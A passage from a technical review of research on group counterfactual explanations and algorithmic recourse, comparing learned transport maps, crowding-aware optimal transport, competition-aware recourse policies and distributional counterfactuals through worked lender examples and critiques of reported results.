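Valero-Leal and colleagues tested the maps on newcomers by splitting each group into ten parts, fitting a map to nine and applying it to the tenth. They repeated this for every part and averaged the results. The newcomers come from the same cluster as the rest of the group, so the test does not cover people unlike the existing members. The researchers evaluated each baseline on the same people for whom it computed counterfactuals, because they regard the baselines as unable to generalise. However, the independent solution here can generalise, since the projection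 formula gives a counterfactual for anyone.

### Transport cost

Valero-Leal and colleagues summarise the results with performance profiles, which show how often each method comes within a given factor of the best method. The table gives their main figures for cost and running time.

| Method | Cost relative to the best method | Running time relative to the fastest method, in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
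| Independent solution | Lowest | Usually the fastest |
| Joint, upper limit only | Lowest | About 1,250 times |
| Joint, both limits | Close to the lowest in 65% of cases, unreliable in the rest | Almost 60,000 times |
| Semidefinite affine, full Gaussian | Within 1.7 times in 90% of cases | Slower than the simpler maps |
| Diagonal affine, commuting Gaussian | Within about 2.3 times in 80% of cases | 1.1 to 1.4 times |
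| Scaled Gaussian | Highest of the learned maps | 1.1 to 1.4 times, and sometimes the fastest |

The joint method with both limits failed to converge in about 35% of cases. Where it converged, it had a lower cost than every learned map, as expected, because it can choose any list of counterfactuals that a map could produce. At K = 1.01, however, the semidefinite and full Gaussian maps had a much lower cost than the joint method, which must be because the solver failed or stopped at a poor solution.

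The paper is unclear about which cases the 35% refers to. In their discussion, Valero-Leal and colleagues link it to K = 1.01, but in an appendix they describe it as 35% of experiments. They also attribute the failures to the two strictest limits, 1.01 and 1.5, which account for 40% of the combinations. If 35% of all combinations failed, and all the failures were at those two limits, the joint method failed in seven out of eight combinations with those limits. The joint method would then be of little use to someone who wants strong protection against collapse, however well it does with looser limits.

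In their abstract, Valero-Leal and colleagues call the additional transport cost of the maps "negligible". In the discussion they report an increase of 30% over the independent solution, without specifying the map or the limit. This figure may understate the increase in transport cost, because they describe it as an increase in W2, while the metric they define is the transport cost, which is W2 squared. If W2 itself is 30% higher, the transport cost is 69% higher. For the four applicants, the semidefinite map with k = 2 raises W2 by 24% and the transport cost by 54%.

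"Negligible" is a more accurate description at the loosest limit, K = 5, where the semidefinite and full Gaussian maps had less than 1.1 times the W2 of the independent solution, but a user who chooses that limit is asking for little protection.

The set-up also keeps the relative extra cost down. Requiring a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5 adds the same distance to everyone's move, so the differences between members matter less. In the lender example, a shared shift has 2.3 times the mean cost of the independent solution when the required total is 4, but only 1.7 times (18 compared with 10.5) when it is 6. Compact clusters have a similar effect, because their members tend to start at similar distances from the boundary. A group that a user picks for other reasons, such as everyone a bank refused last month, could be much more spread out.

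### Distortion

Even when the limits were loose, the maps compressed the groups less than the limits allowed. With the semidefinite and full Gaussian maps, the most compressed pair kept about 85% of its original distance whatever the limit. As the limit loosened, this figure levelled off at about 60% for the diagonal and commuting maps and just under 40% for the scaled Gaussian. The simpler maps have to compress the group in directions that do not help anyone reach the target class.

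But the 85% does not show that a map protects against collapse. Valero-Leal and colleagues measured distances between actual members, and with many features most pairs differ mainly along the boundary. Suppose two people are 1 unit apart across the boundary and 2 units apart along it. The projection removes the first difference but leaves them 2 units apart, which is 89% of the original 2.24. The same projection would send P and S to a single point. Each test part also contains only a tenth of the group, so it may not include a pair like P and S.

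The maps and the independent solution rarely stretched distances, even without an upper limit. Valero-Leal and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbouring people naturally move in parallel unless the boundary is highly non-linear. A straight boundary guarantees parallel movement for the independent solution, so the experiments provide no evidence about how often it occurs with other models.

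### Validity on unseen members

Validity was higher at lower distortion and for simpler maps, and the scaled Gaussian had a validity close to 1 at every limit. The scale of the published plot suggests that no average was far below 0.85. Valero-Leal and colleagues count a counterfactual as valid only if the model gives the target class a probability above 0.8, so one that reaches 0.75 counts as a failure even though the target class is now the most likely.

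Their explanation is that maps with low distortion push many people further past the boundary, which leaves a margin for error. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the shared shift moves P, Q and R further past the lender's boundary than the semidefinite map with k = 2 does, yet both maps fail for the same newcomers, those who start further from the boundary than S.

How freely a map can change the relative weight of the features probably matters more. A scaled Gaussian cannot change it, so the people who start furthest from the boundary also finish with the lowest scores. A new person fails only if they start further away than everyone used to fit the map. In a group of 100, this usually happens to one person, when they are left out of the fitting, so validity is about 99%.

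Other maps can treat the features differently. Suppose a map halved each applicant's income, left their savings alone, and then added 2 to both. The lender would accept all four applicants, but a newcomer with an income of 1.5 and savings of −1 (a debt of 1) would move to (2.75, 1) and be refused because their total would be only 3.75. This person started closer to the boundary than S, and the shared shift would have taken them to an acceptable total of 4.5. A tight distortion limit leaves little room for such reweighting, so the map cannot adapt as closely to the people used to fit it.

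These failures also affect the cost comparison, because someone who stops short of the target has moved less than they needed to. The measured cost of a map with imperfect validity is therefore slightly too low.

### Running time

The independent solution was fastest in 80% of cases, and the scaled Gaussian was fastest in the other 20%. A mixture of three Gaussians took up to 105 times as long as the fastest method in 80% of cases. The joint method with only an upper limit took about 1,250 times as long, although it should give the same answer as the independent solution.

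Valero-Leal and colleagues describe the joint method with both limits as 1,000 times slower in the main text but almost 60,000 times slower in the appendix. The figures may differ because the appendix compares it with the fastest method, usually the independent solution, while the main text compares it with the learned maps, some of which are much slower than the independent solution. The researchers do not explain how they arrived at 1,000.

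Both figures are imprecise measures of the methods themselves. The joint method with both limits needed a different solver from the others, and the researchers set a solver limit of 1,800 seconds. If a run stops at that limit, its ratio depends on the limit chosen (1,800 seconds is 60,000 times 0.03 seconds). Some of the runs that failed to converge might also have succeeded with more time. Valero-Leal and colleagues treat running time as a secondary result and doubt that any implementation is fully optimised. The ordering is still informative because the gap between the simple maps and the joint methods is large.

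### Evolutionary search with hidden coefficients

Another experiment replaced the exact solvers with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. NSGA-II randomly recombines and alters a population of candidate solutions, then keeps those with the best trade-offs between transport cost and distortion. The user therefore did not have to choose a distortion limit in advance.

In this experiment, Valero-Leal and colleagues used the same logistic regression but hid its coefficients and gradients from the algorithm. They present it partly as a test for non-linear classifiers, but the decision boundary was still straight. The experiment therefore tests whether the maps are easy to find without access to the model's internals. It doesn't test whether one affine map can serve a group well when the boundary is curved.

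The researchers report that every learned map did better than the baselines. Among the learned maps, the diagonal map came first, followed by the scaled Gaussian, and the semidefinite affine map and the three-component mixture did worst. This order is nearly the reverse of the one for transport cost. They attribute the ranking to the simpler maps having fewer unknowns, which is plausible for a random search.

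However, the score behind this ranking is hard to interpret. It is a hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of solutions improves on, up to a chosen reference point. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual practice of placing that point slightly beyond the worst values. With that placement, a larger hypervolume is better. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) notes that a set of solutions that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume.

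In their main text, Valero-Leal and colleagues also treat a larger hypervolume as better, but in the appendix they put the reference point at (0, 0), the best possible corner, and say that lower is better. Under the standard definition, every method would score zero with that reference point, because no solution has a cost or distortion below zero. They may have measured the area between the origin and the solutions instead. In that case, a single solution with a rescaled cost of 0.2 and distortion of 0.3 would score 0.06, and a better one at (0.1, 0.1) would score 0.01. But a method that found only a shared shift, with a distortion of 0, would get a perfect score of 0 whatever its cost.

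The printed formula for distortion has a problem too. They define it as

1 − 1 / max(k̂, K̂)

where k̂ and K̂ should measure the strongest compression and the strongest stretching. But the printed formula for k̂ is the smallest ratio of new to old distance, and the one for K̂ is the smallest ratio of old to new distance. For the four applicants' independent solution, these are 0 and 1, so the distortion would be 0 even though P and S collide. The verbal definitions suggest that the formulas are upside down, in which case the distortion would be 1, the maximum. The code would show which version the experiment used.

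Valero-Leal and colleagues posted their preprint on 28 January 2026. In August, the Munich Center for Machine Learning still listed the paper as "to be published", with the preprint available. The paper's ICML 2026 page repeats the claim of negligible extra cost but contains nothing to resolve the discrepancies over cost, running time or hypervolume.

### Conditions outside the tests

None of the datasets has categorical features, such as type of housing or employment. An affine map could move someone 60% of the way from renter to owner, and the experiments do not show how to turn such a change into advice. *DISCOVER* describes the joint method of Carrizosa and colleagues as suitable for mixed tabular data, so a comparison on such data could favour that method.

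The experiments also let every feature change freely. In practice, some features can change in only one direction, such as age, which a person cannot lower. Such restrictions could make a shared map require larger changes, because members with different starting points may be able to make different changes.

Valero-Leal and colleagues did not compare the burden across protected groups, such as women and men or different ethnic groups. They report costs as averages over each cluster, which can hide who bears a greater burden because of a distortion limit, as P, Q and R did among the four applicants. They also did not ask people to use a map or compare it with individual advice.

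The experiments did not test crowding directly either. The distances between members show whether a group keeps its shape, but no experiment limited the number of places at the destination. The experiments also did not compare the learned maps with methods that share a shift or direction, such as GLOBE-CE and GLANCE. The later CEL benchmark by Furman and colleagues does not provide this comparison, since its group-wise comparison leaves out the learned maps.

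## Maps that avoid crowding among the people who move

The bi-Lipschitz constraint limits how tightly a map can pack a group together, but it doesn't account for the people already at the destination. Ehyaei and colleagues start from those people, comparing individual recourse to a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quickest road. They look for advice that still works when everyone follows it, and call it "collective" because it accounts for how people's moves affect one another, whereas Carrizosa and colleagues use the word for counterfactuals found together for a chosen group.

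### Moving onto the accepted population

In the 2024 version of the method, the target distribution comes from people whom the model accepts by a modest margin. The user chooses a share δ, and the method takes the narrowest band of scores above the boundary that contains this share of the population. If the lender has accepted 60 of 100 people and δ is 0.2, the band contains the 20 accepted people with the lowest scores. The method then looks for the way to move all the refused people with the least total movement, so that their distribution matches that of the people in the band. Since the target is fixed, this is a standard optimal transport problem.

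Suppose the four openings from the earlier example, (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), are the data of four people the lender has already accepted, and all four are in the band. The method then gives the same assignment as before, with S at (2, 2) and P at (3, 3), and the mean squared cost is 5 instead of 3.5.

P might reasonably object to being assigned (3, 3), because the lender also accepts (2, 2), which would cost P only 2 instead of 8. Ehyaei and colleagues use the dual form of optimal transport to relate the assignment to prices in a competitive market. Suppose a place at (2, 2) carried a charge of 6, places at (1, 3) and (3, 1) a charge of 4 each, and the place at (3, 3) no charge. Each applicant's assigned place would then cost them no more in total than any other. For P, (2, 2) would cost 2 + 6 = 8, the same as (3, 3). But lenders do not charge such prices, so P has a reason to follow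 the advice only if crowding at (2, 2) would actually harm P.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested this version on artificial two-dimensional data with wavy, straight and circular boundaries. They set δ to 0.2 and drew 100 points each from the refused population and the band. They also tried a softer version with an adjustable weight on matching the target. At a weight of 0, it gave much the same advice as the nearest-point rule. As the weight rose towards 1, it matched the band more closely but at a higher cost. They did not use real data because they could have measured only the extra cost, not the benefit of less competition. They left open how to choose δ, which would require a model of how competition affects costs.

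### Effort against crowding

Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2025), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, replace the fixed target with a penalty. Let μ be the distribution of the refused people, ν that of the accepted people, and T#μ the push-forward of μ by the map T. They look for the map that minimises

(mean of c(x, T(x))^q)^(1/q) + λ χ²(T#μ, ν)

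The first term is effort. If c is distance and q is 2, it is the square root of the mean squared distance. The second term is the chi-squared divergence, which for a list of places j is

χ²(T#μ, ν) = Σ (mⱼ − νⱼ)² / νⱼ

where mⱼ is the share of the movers who end up at place j and νⱼ is the share of the accepted people already there. Expanding the square gives Σ mⱼ (mⱼ / νⱼ) − 1. The penalty is therefore the average crowding that a mover meets, minus 1, if the ratio mⱼ / νⱼ measures crowding.

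With a quarter of the accepted people at each of the four places, the independent solution puts half the movers at (2, 2), where the ratio is 2, and a quarter each at (1, 3) and (3, 1), where it is 1. The average ratio is 1.5, so the penalty is 0.5. The assignment that fills all four places has a penalty of 0, but its effort is √5, or 2.24, compared with √3.5, or 1.87, for the independent solution. It is the better map if λ is above about 0.73.

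The 2025 penalty compares the movers with everyone the model accepts, not only with those in a band near the boundary. A large λ would therefore push some refused applicants towards the profiles of the lender's richest customers.

### Does density show where there is room?

The penalty is based on a model of how populations settle. Each point x has resources r(x), and people are spread over the points with density u(x). In equilibrium, density is proportional to resources. Intuitively, people keep moving to wherever there are more resources per person, until no such place is left. If the accepted population is in equilibrium, its density shows how resources are distributed, and newcomers who copy that distribution will not overload any one place.

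This is plausible for something like a labour market, where the number of nurses or plumbers at work roughly indicates the number of jobs. But even there, density shows how many places exist, not how many are free. Suppose one district has 100 houses with 90 occupied, and another has 40 houses with 10 occupied. If 20 newcomers followed the density of residents, 18 would go to the first district and 2 to the second. The first has only 10 vacancies, so 8 people would find no house, while 28 houses in the second would stay empty.

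The assumption is even weaker for loans, because reaching the point "income 2, savings 2" doesn't use up anything specific to that point. There may be few accepted people with high savings and a low income simply because few people in the population have both.

In 2024, Ehyaei and colleagues gave a separate reason for following density: hidden costs may have kept people out of sparse areas. This is a fair argument for using density to judge which changes are realistic, but it doesn't address whether an area has room for more people. An area can also be sparse because nobody has tried it, in which case it may be the best place to send people. The chi-squared penalty rules out sending anyone to an area with no accepted people, because dividing by νⱼ = 0 makes the penalty infinite.

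The comparison also does not account for how many people move. Both μ and ν are distributions with total weight 1, so the penalty is the same whether 4 or 4,000 refused people join the four already accepted. If the movers are distributed exactly like the accepted population, resources per person fall by the same proportion everywhere, but every place may still be overcrowded.

### From a map to unbalanced transport

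The best map may not exist, and where it does it can be hard to find. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore relax the problem twice. They first replace the map with a transport plan π. Write π₁ for the weights that leave each starting point and π₂ for the weights that arrive at each destination. The problem becomes

minimise (Σ π(i, j) c(i, j)^q)^(1/q) + λ₂ χ²(π₂, ν), subject to π₁ = μ

Every map is also a plan, so allowing plans cannot raise the lowest objective value and may lower it. At λ₂ = 0.73, the two maps compared above tie at 2.24. A plan that sends half of P's weight to (2, 2) and half to (3, 3) scores 2.15, with an effort of √4.25, or about 2.06, and an unweighted penalty of 0.125. The set of plans is convex, and so is the objective when q = 1. For larger q, the root makes the effort term concave, so a solver could still stop at a solution that is not the best.

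The second step drops the rule that all the weight at each starting point must leave it. A penalty takes its place:

minimise (Σ π(i, j) c(i, j)^q)^(1/q) + λ₁ D(π₁, μ) + λ₂ χ²(π₂, ν)

where D is another measure of the difference between two distributions. This is unbalanced optimal transport. Ordinary transport requires supply and demand to match exactly, while unbalanced transport can create or destroy weight at a price. As λ₁ grows, the solution approaches that of the previous problem.

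For recourse, destroying weight means partly giving up on people who would have to move far. In a simplified case, the effort is the mean squared distance, there is no crowding penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that compares distributions using logarithms. An applicant whose squared distance is C then keeps a share e^(−C/λ₁) of their weight. With λ₁ = 10, P, Q and R keep 82% of theirs and S keeps 45%.

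The second step speeds up the computation. With the KL divergence as D, Ehyaei and colleagues can use a projected-gradient solver, which repeatedly takes a step downhill and then returns to the permitted set. Each iteration takes time proportional to the number of refused people times the number of accepted people. If the KL divergence also replaces the chi-squared penalty, they can use Sinkhorn-type algorithms, which rescale the rows and columns of the plan in turn until both fit.

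### Reading advice off the plan

The solved plan is a table with a row for each refused person and a column for each accepted person. Dividing a refused person's row by its total gives a probability for each destination. The person's advice is one destination drawn with these probabilities, so it is always the profile of an actual accepted person. The solver has reduced S's weight to less than half a person, but S still receives advice. If S follows it, the destination will be more crowded than it is in the plan.

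Ehyaei and colleagues call this "compute once, explain many", because nobody in the table needs a separate optimisation. But a newcomer has no row in the table, so their advice has to come from a map that is either fitted to the plan or computed directly. In 2024 they obtained the map with the back-and-forth method, a fast algorithm that works when the cost is a symmetric, strictly convex function of the displacement.

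They also argued that under mild conditions such a map is smooth in both directions, so similar people get similar advice. This smoothness depends on the shape of the target. If the accepted people form two separate clusters, no continuous map can spread a connected group of refused people over both, so any map that reaches both clusters must send some near neighbours to different ones.

The destination can be far away, so the method also offers a path to it. With squared distance as the cost, the person who starts at x is at

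(1 − t) x + t T(x)

at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. Everyone moves in a straight line at constant speed. Halfway through, S is at (1, 1), where P began, and P is at (2, 2). The lender would already accept P there, so the second half of P's journey only makes room for S. Straight lines also ignore the order in which people can do things, and half a university degree may be worth little. Ehyaei and colleagues say that the intermediate steps avoid crowding, but the penalty itself applies only to where people finish.

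### Competition cost and recourse cost in the experiments

The 2025 experiments use three real datasets, Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) and HELOC (home equity credit), and an artificial one, Moons (two interlocking crescents). Ehyaei and colleagues report the cost of competition, the cost of recourse and the total. They compare their method with six others: Wachter and colleagues' search, a random search in growing spheres, a method for tree ensembles (FOCUS), a method that guards against later changes in the model (ROAR), and two that search with generative models of the data (CCHVAE and CLUE).

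*Collective Counterfactual Explanations* says in its abstract that its method's advantages over existing ones lie "particularly in aligning with collective objectives". This is as expected, because an exact nearest-point search has the lowest possible recourse cost among methods that get everyone accepted. The collective method can therefore achieve a lower total of recourse cost and competition only by reducing competition. The total also depends on how heavily competition is weighted relative to recourse cost.

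All six alternatives advise one person at a time, and none tries to reduce competition. If the experiment scores competition with the same population model that the penalty uses, only the collective method optimises what the experiment measures. A low score then shows that the solver works, but not that existing density is a good measure of room for more people. Testing that would require data on whether people who followed the advice obtained a place. A comparison with a group method, such as Carrizosa and colleagues', would also show how much of the gain comes from the population model and how much from planning people's moves together.

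### A fixed number of places

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) models the limited number of places directly. A decision-maker scores everyone and accepts the highest-scoring people, up to a fixed share α of the population. The lowest accepted score is the threshold. After the refused people have acted on their advice, the decision-maker rescores everyone with the same model and sets a new threshold that accepts the same share. A lottery breaks ties at the threshold.

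Ordinary recourse fails here because someone who moves exactly to the old threshold still ranks below everyone who was already above it, and those people fill the places. This happens even if the threshold does not rise.

In the lender example, suppose there are only four loans, and the four accepted people, with totals of 4, 4, 4 and 6, compete for them again. Each refused applicant can move a distance of at most 3. The table shows three policies.

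| Advice | Chance of a loan, averaged over P, Q, R and S | Mean squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to the old threshold, 4 | 43% | 3.5 |
| Everyone moves to 4.1 | 75% | 3.76 |
| P, Q and R move to 4.1, and S stays put | 75% | 1.65 |

Under the first policy, the person with a total of 6 gets a loan, and seven people with a total of 4 draw lots for the remaining three. Their chance is as high as 43% only because three of the accepted people were exactly on the threshold. The second policy moves the four refused applicants just past those three, but only three loans are left for them. The third policy saves S a costly move without changing the number of successful applicants.

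Jabbari studies this choice of whom to advise and how high they should aim. A policy gives each refused person a target score and a recommendation to act or not. Anyone who acts makes the cheapest change that reaches the target, within a common budget. Jabbari compares three kinds of policy:

- a common target for everyone who can reach it
- personalised targets, with a recommendation for everyone who can reach theirs
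- personalised targets, with a recommendation for selected people only

The objective is mean cost minus λ times validity, where validity is now the chance of acceptance after the threshold has moved. Both mean cost and validity are averages over everyone initially refused, including people who receive no recommendation and people who make an effort and are still refused.

The difficulty is that each person's advice affects the threshold for everyone. Jabbari replaces the jump from refusal to acceptance with a smooth curve, so that person i has an acceptance value aᵢ(t, θ) between 0 and 1, where t is the threshold and θ the parameters of the policy. With k places, the threshold has to satisfy Σ aᵢ(t, θ) = k. Differentiating both sides gives the effect of a change in policy on the threshold:

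dt/dθ = − (Σ ∂aᵢ/∂θ) / (Σ ∂aᵢ/∂t)

The denominator is negative because a higher threshold means fewer acceptances. A policy change that would raise total acceptance at the old threshold therefore raises the threshold. Including this effect lets an ordinary gradient method account for the competition that the recommended changes will cause.

### What anticipating the threshold achieves

Jabbari ran the policies on four real datasets (Adult, German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and ACSIncome, which is Californian census survey data) and two artificial ones. By default, the budget was 0.75 standardised units of distance and there were places for 40% of the population. Advice to reach the old threshold required people to move but barely improved on doing nothing, as expected from the ranking argument.

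Common targets usually gave the better trade-off at low and moderate validity, while personalised targets reached the highest validity at a higher cost. With λ = 3, the average cost for people who received advice under both approaches was 0.51 to 0.58 with a common target and 0.70 to 0.75, nearly the whole budget, with personalised targets and selection.

Personalised targets can do worse than a common target, which is surprising because a personalised policy could in principle give everyone the same target. Jabbari suggests overfitting as a cause. The form of the policy may also contribute. It places each target some fraction of the way from the old threshold to the highest score the person can reach, and the simple formula for that fraction cannot in general give everyone the same target.

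The next table shows how the personalised policy with selection responds to changes. The rows use different datasets and values of λ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Dataset | Validity | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget rises from 0.25 to 1.5 | ACSIncome | 9.6% to 51.4% | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| Places rise from 20% to 60% of the population | Artificial | 7.1% to 26.3% | 0.10 to 0.32 |
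| Everyone eligible acts, not only those selected | Artificial | 13.9% to 14.4% | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Share of people who follow the advice rises from half to all | German Credit | 20.9% to 31.2% | 0.25 to 0.49 |

With the largest budget on ACSIncome, a common target achieved about the same validity at a cost of only 0.61. The third row supports selection, because most of the extra effort went into failed attempts. In the last row, half the people following the advice produced two thirds of the validity, because each faced fewer rivals. The German Credit result is less certain than the others because its scoring model was weak, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking).

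Selection again raises the problem of consistency, because a policy can save effort by recommending nothing to people who could have succeeded. Jabbari also found that, in the Adult data, the policy recommended action to 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women.

The objective does not include the people who lose their places. With places for 40% of the population, a validity of 51.4% among the other 60% means that newcomers take about 31 of every 40 places, so more than three quarters of the people accepted at first would be refused. Jabbari acknowledges that these people may lose out, but the model covers only one round, in which they do not respond. In the lender example, the three people with a total of 4 could each regain the lead by adding a little more than 0.1, and P, Q and R would then have to move again. A single-round model therefore probably overestimates how long a successful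 change lasts.

### Crowding at a place and competition by rank

Jabbari names the congestion penalty of Ehyaei and colleagues as one of the closest earlier approaches but does not test it, because the two models differ too much for a direct comparison. The four-loan example gives a rough idea of the difference. Moving the refused applicants onto the profiles of the accepted ones gives P a total of 6 and Q, R and S a total of 4. This doubles the number of people at each profile without adding any loans. P is sure of a loan, but Q, R and S draw lots for the two remaining loans with the three accepted people who also have a total of 4. The refused applicants' average chance of a loan is 50%, at a mean cost of 5.

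The learned map of Valero-Leal and colleagues does better in this case. The semidefinite map with k = 2 takes P, Q and R to a total of 5 and S to 4, so three of the four get loans, at a mean cost of 5.38. But this is luck, because the map overshoots the boundary to keep the group from collapsing, and the overshoot happens to carry three members past their rivals. The map depends only on the group and the boundary, so if the three accepted people on the threshold had totals of 5.5 instead, the map would be the same and all four applicants would be refused.

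Jabbari's method has the opposite weakness. It accounts for how many places are available but controls only people's scores, so it can send several people to the same point. With a target score of 4.1, the smallest move for both P and S ends at (2.05, 2.05). This is harmless if they are competing for loans from a common pool, where only their rank matters, but if they are looking for houses, they collide in the way the learned map was designed to prevent.

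## Moving a population to a target distribution of outputs

Some models' predictions matter mainly in aggregate. *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (You, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a retailer whose model predicts each customer's spending from the discounts and product recommendations the customer receives. The retailer uses these predictions to forecast revenue, and wants to know how its discounts and recommendations as a whole would have to change for predicted spending to follow a different distribution. The changes should stay close to current practice, because drastic ones may be impractical.

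The user therefore specifies a whole distribution of outputs, y*. The method looks for a distribution of inputs that resembles the current one and makes the model's outputs closely follow y*. The retailer could use the result to plan its discounts, or to check whether the model is consistent with what the retailer knows about its customers. No one in this example is seeking recourse, since the retailer sets the discounts and the customers haven't applied for anything.

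### Comparing quantiles

Outputs are single numbers, so pairing them by rank gives the smallest average squared gap. Suppose the model predicts that four customers will spend £10, £20, £30 and £60, and the retailer would prefer £20, £30, £30 and £40. Both sets average £30, so comparing averages would show no difference. Pairing by rank gives gaps of 10, 10, 0 and −20, and the squared Wasserstein distance is (100 + 100 + 0 + 400) / 4 = 150.

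The same calculation works for distributions of any size. The quantile function F⁻¹(q) gives the value below which a share q of the distribution lies, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. The squared distance between the outputs y and the target y* is the average squared gap between matching quantiles:

W2²(y, y*) = ∫₀¹ (F_y⁻¹(q) − F_y*⁻¹(q))² dq

Matching quantiles is optimal for any strictly convex cost, not only squared distance (*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, 2025). For n points, it takes about n log n steps, the same as sorting them (*Differentiable Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Plans*, 2025). This is far fewer than the Hungarian algorithm needs for a large group.

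Inputs usually have several features, so there is no single way to rank them. You et al. compare groups of inputs with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance there, and averages the squared distances over lines in all directions. The table shows this calculation in four directions for the four refused applicants and the four openings from the earlier example.

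| Direction | Applicants, sorted | Openings, sorted | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 |
| Savings | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 |
| Across the boundary | 0, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 2.83, 2.83, 2.83, 4.24 | 5 |
| Along the boundary | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 0 |

These four directions average 2.5, and the average over all directions is about 2.36, while the full squared distance is 5. The sliced distance can never be larger than the full one, because each projection leaves out movement at right angles to it and each direction can pair the points differently. *Towards Understanding Gradient Dynamics of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance via Critical Point Analysis* (2025) quotes this result from earlier work. The gap widens with the number of features. If everyone makes the same move, the squared sliced distance is the squared length of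 that move divided by d, so with ten features it is a tenth of the full squared distance. A user who sets a limit on the sliced distance has to allow for this gap.

The sliced distance is still a true distance. Peyré proves that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. You et al. also chose it because the error in estimating it from a sample does not grow with the number of features, and they can derive confidence limits from its quantiles.

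### Two conditions with confidence limits

Let X be the group's current data, X′ the counterfactual data and b the model. The user sets a limit Uₓ on the change in inputs and a limit U_y on the remaining distance from the target outputs. The problem is to

maximise p over X′ and p, subject to

p ≤ Pr[SW²(X′, X) < Uₓ]

p ≤ Pr[W2²(b(X′), y*) < U_y]

p ≥ 1 − α/2

where SW² is the squared sliced distance and Pr means probability. These are chance constraints, conditions that have to hold with at least a given probability. In slides for the conference talk, You (2025) labels the first condition "proximity" and the second "effect". The first resembles the Wasserstein limit that Carrizosa and colleagues suggested.

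The conditions are probabilistic because the data are a sample. A hundred customers represent a much larger population, and the distance between two samples may differ from the distance between their populations. You et al. set α to 0.1, so each condition has to hold with a probability of at least 95%. *DISCOVER*, a later paper with some of the same authors, describes this as a 95% guarantee that both conditions hold together, but two separate 95% guarantees ensure only a 90% probability that both hold.

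To check a condition, the method computes an upper confidence limit, a value that the true distance is unlikely to exceed. One way to do this uses a classical bound on sampling error, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With n points, the true quantile at level u lies between the sample quantiles at u − β and u + β, where

β = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

For 100 points and α = 0.1, β is about 0.136, so the population's median lies between the sample's 36th and 64th percentiles. At each level, the method takes the largest gap between the two distributions that these ranges allow. It then averages the gaps, leaving out a share δ of the levels at each end. The output condition counts as met if this average is below U_y. The input condition works the same way, with the ranges widened to allow for testing many directions at once.

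The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For 100 people, this band has no finite upper limit for quantiles above the 86th percentile, so the average has to leave out at least the top and bottom 14%. For 50 people, it has to leave out 19% at each end. The check therefore excludes the people with the most extreme outputs, who may most need a change. The bound also assumes that the points are independent random draws, but the algorithm chooses the counterfactual points together, partly to make this bound small.

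The printed formula also mistakenly averages the unsquared gaps, whereas the proof squares each gap before averaging. For outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, squaring makes a gap smaller, so the printed limit is, if anything, too high. For gaps larger than 1, it can be too low.

### Matching points and moving them

The algorithm replaces the two conditions with a weighted sum:

(1 − η) SW²(X′, X) + η W2²(b(X′), y*)

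The weight η lies between 0 and 1. A low η keeps the inputs close to the original data, and a high η brings the outputs close to the target. The algorithm starts from a copy of the group's data with a little random noise added, then repeats these steps:

1. Hold the points still and match them. In each direction, sort the projected points and pair them by rank with the original ones. Sort the model's outputs and pair them with the target outputs.
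2. Compute the two upper confidence limits and update η.
3. Hold the pairs fixed and move every point a short way in the direction that lowers the weighted sum fastest.

It stops when the points barely move. If both limits are then below their thresholds, it returns the points, and otherwise it returns nothing.

The compromise between the two distances matters a lot if the outputs are decisions. Suppose the population is only P, Q and R, who each have a total of 2, and the target for each is 4, the exact total the lender requires. The best solution adds the same amount a to everyone's income and savings. The squared sliced distance is a² and the squared output distance is (2 − 2a)², so the weighted sum is lowest at a = 4η / (1 + 3η).

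| Weight η | Added to each feature | Final total | Input distance (squared) | Output distance (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 3.14 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 3.95 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

The lender refuses all three applicants in every row. If Uₓ were 0.7 and U_y were 0.2, the solution with η = 0.5 would meet both conditions (ignoring sampling error), but no one would get a loan. The user can correct for this by setting a higher target. With a target of 5 and the same η, all three would reach 4.4.

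The user does not choose η directly; the algorithm sets it from the room left under each threshold. If only one condition fails, that condition gets priority. If both hold, η is the room left for inputs divided by the total room left, so the condition closer to failing gets more weight. In the example with η = 0.5, the room is 0.06 for inputs and 0.04 for outputs, so the new η is 0.6. Re-solving the whole problem at 0.6 would raise the input distance to 0.73, over its threshold. To keep η from swinging back and forth, the algorithm confines it to an interval that shrinks at every step.

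On a dataset about cardiovascular disease, η stayed at its maximum until the 57th step, when the outputs first came close enough to the target and the algorithm began to balance the two conditions. You and colleagues prove that some value of η gives the solution of the original problem, but their proof assumes that the best points change continuously with η, which may not hold for a complicated model. They also prove that the algorithm eventually settles, though possibly on a poor solution.

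### Tests on credit and reoffending data

The main comparison uses HELOC (home equity credit) and COMPAS (reoffending), with three types of model for each. You and colleagues took people with the unfavourable prediction and set the favourable one as the target for all of them, so this test does resemble recourse. The table gives the results for a neural network on HELOC, averaged over ten runs. DiCE finds counterfactuals for one person at a time. For the step cost, taken from AReS, each feature is divided into bins, and every move from one bin to the next adds to the cost.

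| Method | Validity | Distance between input distributions | Step cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 2% | 0.000 | 0.04 | 12 |
| GLOBE-CE | 96% | 8.521 | 3.35 | 5 |
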